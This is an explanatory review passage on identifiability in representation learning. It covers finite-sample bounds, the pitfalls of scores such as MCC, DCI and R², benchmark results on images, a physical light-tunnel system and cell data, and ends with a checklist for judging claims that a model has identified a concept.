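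Nonlinear ICA is harder to analyse. The infinite-data proofs for methods with an auxiliary variable differentiate an equation that holds at every possible observation. A finite dataset gives only an approximate equation at scattered points. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* therefore replaces the derivatives with differences between nearby points, and bounds how much the true latent variables still depend on combinations of learned coordinates. This bound shrinks as the dataset grows. It also depends on the network's size, because a larger network can approximate the ideal solution more closely but needs more data to learn it.

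Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims that the number of samples needed for the same kind of method grows in proportion to the number of latent variables and to 1/ε², where ε is the shortfall of the MCC from 1. Ten times as much data would then reduce the error by 68%. In Jiang's own simulations, the best of 15 configurations implied a reduction of only 0.3%. Jiang attributes the gap to training that stops short of the optimum, but the rule is still a poor guide to how much data a project needs.

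In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove explicit rates for causal representation learning with linear mixing. Their method uses environments in which interventions hold several latent variables constant at once, and the learner doesn't need to know which ones. For every two latent variables, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The method also needs passive data recorded at two noise levels. With that data, nine such environments can be enough for 100 latent variables.

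To recover the causal graph of d latent variables from p observed variables and n samples, the weakest arrow must have a strength of at least about

√(d² log(pn)/n).

The formula leaves out a constant factor. With 1,000 observed variables, a weakest arrow of strength 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, 10 latent variables would require about 190,000 samples and 100 would require about 24 million.

Recovering the latent variables takes fewer samples than recovering the graph. The typical error in each column of the mixing matrix is about √(r log(pn)/n), where r is the largest number of latent variables that any environment leaves free to vary. Since r is at most d, about 190,000 samples would reduce this error to 0.1 for 100 latent variables, again taking the constant to be 1. Lee and colleagues cite only one earlier error bound for this kind of problem, which shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving that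 bound takes 16 times as much data, while halving the new one takes roughly four times as much.

### Choosing between equally good models

Developers usually decide which network to keep by comparing losses on held-out data. This fails when several networks fit equally well but have different latent variables. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with two-dimensional representations. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. The predictions also differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this pair shows that networks with similar losses can have different representations, but it doesn't show the same for networks with nearly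 identical predictions.

The two models in the earlier example from Squires and Ravikumar have the same likelihood on any dataset, so there is even less to compare. In one, the variation comes from a noisy step from concept to observation, and in the other it comes from more varied concepts. A rule of choosing the model with less noise selects the second, and a rule of choosing the model with less varied concepts selects the first, but the data can't show which rule is right.

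Theorems about approximate recovery therefore have to include a selection rule. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* selects, among all models that fit the data, the one that comes closest to preserving distances. Finding that model is a difficult optimisation problem in practice. If a developer could solve it, the result would partly test the assumption that the true mixing function roughly preserves distances. The true model is one of the candidates, so if even the best candidate distorts distances badly, the true mixing function does too. But finding a candidate with little distortion doesn't prove that the true function has little.

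A few examples labelled with the true concepts give a more direct test, since a developer can score every candidate against them. Some benchmarks already select models this way. Nelson and colleagues, for example, compared autoencoders under a protocol that uses the known factors to choose each method's settings. The resulting scores show what each method can achieve with the right settings, but a user without such labels would have no reliable way to find those settings.

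## What have tests on real data found?

Any test of recovery needs a score, and the common scores can be wrong even when researchers know the true latent variables. Joshi and colleagues tested these scores on latent variables drawn from a known distribution. They wrote each encoder as a formula, such as "rescale every variable" or "mix them all linearly", instead of training a network. They knew what each encoder had recovered, so any misleading result had to come from the score, not poor training. Most tests used five latent variables and 1,000 examples.

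### When scores mislead

Correlated latent variables can make a mixed representation look separated. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the encoder returns

ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and ẑ₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂.

The correlation between each learned coordinate and its best match is (1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ), so the MCC has the same value. It is 0.89 when ρ = 0 and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, although the encoder is the same in both cases. If two variables nearly always rise and fall together, a mixture of them tracks each one closely. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed every variable.

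When variables were correlated, the DCI score had the opposite problem and fell close to zero for mixed encoders that had kept all the information, which made them hard to distinguish from encoders that had learned nothing. The correlation didn't affect R², but R² can't detect linear mixing.

A representation can also score well while missing variables. If an encoder keeps one of ten independent variables and discards the rest, MCC is still 1, because it averages only over matched pairs. R² averages over all ten variables and falls to about 0.1. But R² can also fall when the omission is harmless. In the earlier electrical circuit, for example, a representation can leave out voltage without losing information, because the other two variables determine it. In a similar test, the regression failed to reconstruct the omitted variable from the other two, so R² fell.

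Many representations have more coordinates than there are latent variables. An encoder might store an angle as its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle, though neither does alone. MCC compares one coordinate at a time, so this kind of encoder scored only about 0.85. When the encoder spread each variable over ten coordinates, the score fell to about 0.65. DCI scores became too high instead. For linear mixtures, they rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of variables.

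MCC pairs each variable with its best match, so when there are many candidates and few examples, some will match by chance. With half as many coordinates as examples, random numbers had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues therefore distrust MCC when there are fewer than about ten examples per coordinate.

That rule is crude, because the number of coordinates affects the chance score much less than the number of examples does. By their own formula, the chance score for m coordinates and n examples is roughly √(2 log m / n), which is only about 0.2 for a language model with 4,096 coordinates and 400 examples. But the formula underestimates the chance score in small samples, so measuring it directly with random numbers is safer.

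The table adapts Joshi and colleagues' advice.

| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Independent variables, and as many coordinates as variables | MCC, R² or DCI, depending on the claim |
| Correlated variables | R², which can support only a claim of linear recovery |
| More coordinates than variables | Several scores, and the same scores for a representation with the right number of coordinates |
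| Variables that may be missing | R² for each variable separately |
| Few examples per coordinate | The score of a random representation of the same size |

### Images with known factors

Benchmark image datasets include the true value of every factor, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven such datasets to compare six methods that learn without labels, using six settings and 50 random seeds for each method. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the study, concludes that the settings and the random seed mattered more than the choice of method.

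This would be a minor problem if users could tell which settings were good. Locatello and colleagues tested this by picking the settings that did best on one dataset by one score, then comparing the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when only the random seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score changed too. Someone with new, unlabelled data has to rely on settings chosen on other datasets.

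Since then, many of the gains have come from extra information, such as the paired images discussed earlier. Nelson and colleagues returned to learning without labels, using a plain autoencoder followed by linear ICA. The table shows their results for modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor. The middle column gives the best result from three specialised methods, taken from an earlier study.

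| Dataset | Autoencoder alone | Best specialised method | Autoencoder with ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes 3D | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| MPI 3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

ICA greatly improved the scores on rendered images but barely helped on the photographs. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility theorem, because ICA relies on assumptions about the factors and the mixing function. The scores also come from settings chosen using the true factors.

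*CausalVerse* (2025) tries to make benchmarks more realistic by using detailed simulations whose latent variables and causal relations are known. The simulations range from still scenes to interactions between several agents. Li and colleagues used them to test causal constraints combined with different training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or filling in hidden parts. Whether a constraint helped depended strongly on the task. Developers therefore need experiments, as well as theorems about the constraints, to choose which constraints and tasks to combine.

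### A physical system with known controls

Simulated images usually lack the noise and imperfections of real instruments. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three causal methods on a light tunnel, a chamber in which light from a coloured source at one end passes through two rotating polarising filters to a camera at the other. The latent variables are the five control settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two filters.

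The researchers set these controls themselves, so they knew the true values. They also chose how the controls depended on one another, following each method's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests whether the methods work with a real mixing function, but not whether their causal assumptions fit the real world. An ordinary network trained on the true settings could recover all five controls from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

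For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a simulator that produces similar images and sensor readings without noise. The table shows results for two of the methods. The first, by Buchholz and colleagues, learns by distinguishing data with interventions from data without them. The second, CITRIS, learns from sequences labeled with the control that changed at each step.

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
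|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive method, errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² between learned variables and the matching controls | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS, highest R² with a different control | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on simulated data and failed on real data. A graph of five variables can have at most ten arrows, so 7.6 errors leave little of it correct. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. The light flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own errors, and the strength of both effects depends on the filter angles. The method assumes a noiseless mixing function and has to detect subtle differences between environments. Even the score of 0.891 may be somewhat too high, because the controls were correlated.

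CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Its developers had used the true latent values to select models during training. Gamella and colleagues left this step out because a real user wouldn't have those values.

The third method compares several "views" of the same event and tries to recover the variables they share. It recovered the light's colour from the camera images and the light sensors, even though different colours could produce similar sensor readings, which violates the theory's assumptions. It failed to recover a filter's angle from the images and a sensor that measures it almost perfectly; only the sensor's encoder learned the angle.

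One possible reason is that the brightness of the image depends mainly on the difference between the two filter angles, while the position of each filter shows up only in a faint halo of reflections around the edge. A network with the same architecture could use the halo when trained on the true angles, but the multiview training apparently didn't lead the encoder to do so. Gamella and colleagues present a similar explanation as a guess.

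The researchers first reproduced the methods' published results on synthetic data, then tried many settings on the new data. For the multiview method and CITRIS, they couldn't rule out that an unsuitable architecture or too little data caused the poor results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the methods as available to users than against the theorems behind them. The results are discouraging because the light tunnel is much simpler than most systems researchers want to study, although success on it wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere.

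### Cells and genes

In biology, researchers usually don't know the true latent variables, so they have to test whether a representation is useful for another task. Nelson and colleagues did this with OpenPhenom, a large network trained to fill in missing parts of microscope images of cells. These images contain "batch effects", differences caused by the microscope, the laboratory or the plate that held the cells. A classifier that learns these differences may fail on a new plate.

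Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been disabled, and tested them on plates that the classifiers hadn't seen. They compared the original representation with three altered versions: whitened, whitened and then rotated by ICA, and, as a control, whitened and then rotated at random. The table averages the results over six genes. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows how much higher the AUC was with the most useful quarter of the coordinates than with the rest.

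| Representation | AUC on new plates | Advantage of the top quarter of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 16% |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 33% |
| Whitened, then randomly rotated | 0.70 | 29% |
| Whitened, then rotated by ICA | 0.73 | 39% |

ICA beat whitening alone for all six genes, though whitening produced most of the improvement. The random rotation shows that the direction of the axes affects this classifier, as expected, because its decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time.

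Nelson and colleagues interpret the results as a separation of biological variation from batch effects, but the evidence is indirect. Information about the disabled gene became more concentrated in a few coordinates, and predictions transferred better to new plates. These results don't show that any coordinate represents a single biological process, or that the useful coordinates contain no information about the plate.

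Nelson and colleagues also compared separately trained copies of existing networks. ICA achieved 40% of the improvement in agreement that the best possible rotation could give for two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, and 25% for two copies of the language model Pythia. ICA thus removed some of the difference between runs, but these comparisons measure only consistency.

Experiments that alter genes seem well suited to causal representation learning, because each alteration is an intervention. But many theorems require interventions on every latent variable, and *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* argues that real experiments rarely meet this condition. One widely used dataset has about 284 kinds of alteration and measurements of about 19,000 genes. Some latent variables probably stayed untouched, though these numbers don't prove it, because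 genes are not latent variables. The variables meant to represent the interventions may then also capture background activity that no experiment changed.

The paper's method, PerturbedVAE, divides the latent variables into a background block and a block that responds to interventions. A penalty reduces differences in the background block between altered and unaltered cells. The theorem guarantees recovery of the responsive variables up to order, scale and shift if there are enough varied interventions, including some that cut each responsive variable off from its causes. The background is recoverable only up to a linear map. In simulations, the penalty raised R² for the background from 0.66 to 0.97 and MCC for the responsive variables from 0.81 to 0.86.

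After training on data from real cells with single genes altered, PerturbedVAE predicted the effects of altering two genes at once. It had lower errors than four earlier causal methods and several large pretrained models, but a slightly higher error than a simple model that adds the two separate effects (0.449 compared with 0.442). PerturbedVAE did much better than the additive model on R² for individual cells, which was 0.98 for PerturbedVAE and negative for the additive model.

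A model can therefore predict combined effects well without identifying any latent variables. The causal graph that PerturbedVAE learned did include some known relationships, such as TP73 activating CDKN1A, a gene that helps stop cells from dividing. The paper calls this supportive evidence, not a comprehensive biological validation. A stronger test would count the graph's false arrows as well as those that match known relationships.

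### Is exact recovery the right goal?

In response to the gap between theory and practice, *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) calls for a theory that starts from how real networks behave. It discusses SimCLR, a popular method that trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. One theorem guarantees recovery of the latent variables if the alterations shift them equally in all directions on a sphere. SimCLR depends on large crops, which don't shift them equally. A later theorem allows shifts of different sizes in different directions, but it doesn't explain why the network often loses some latent variables, or why an earlier layer often works better than the last one.

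They want identifiability theory to cover finite data, the course of training, and choices such as architecture and starting weights. They think a guarantee has value only if it explains observed behaviour or helps to develop a theory that does. They also argue that more data can seem to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks when the training set has grown to include those tasks. This is their response to the view that larger models and datasets matter more than theory.

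Gamella and colleagues instead see engineering as the bottleneck. They think the theory is already quite advanced but that researchers have neglected the work needed to apply it. Many methods lacked public, well-documented code, and small choices in preparing the data or designing the network drastically affected the results.

Others question whether users need to recover every latent variable. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* calls full recovery "often unnecessary" and argues that finding the variables relevant to a task can support planning and transfer under weaker assumptions. Li and colleagues describe recovering latent variables in blocks as a weaker but often more realistic goal. Nelson and colleagues consider exact recovery generally unrealistic for modern networks. Reizinger and colleagues partly agree. They note that researchers tend to view partial recovery negatively,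 even though some latent variables may not matter for later use.

How much recovery is enough depends on the purpose. A biologist who only wants accurate predictions on new plates can judge a representation by those predictions. An engineer who needs a car's encoder to separate pedestrians from red lights can't confirm that it does from correct braking alone. A less complete representation can even score higher on broad accuracy tests. Reizinger and colleagues point out that encoding an object's orientation doesn't improve a network's ImageNet accuracy if the class doesn't depend on orientation. Some networks that capture more latent variables have slightly lower classification accuracy.

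### How to check a claim that a model has "identified" a concept

1. Find out what ambiguity remains. If the claim holds only up to a linear map, a probe can read the concept, but no single coordinate has to represent it.
2. Look for a comparison with known values of the concept. Agreement between training runs shows only that the runs are consistent.
3. Compare the theorem's assumptions with the data. Noise, correlated concepts and variables that never changed are common reasons for a mismatch.
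4. Check that the score can detect the kind of error that matters, and compare it with the score of a random representation of the same size.
5. Ask how the researchers chose the model's settings. If they used the true concept values, expect worse results without them.
6. Compare the model with something simple, such as a probe on raw pixels, a random rotation or an additive model.
7. Test the concept on examples where its usual companions are absent. A coordinate for "pumpkin" should still respond to a pumpkin in daylight.
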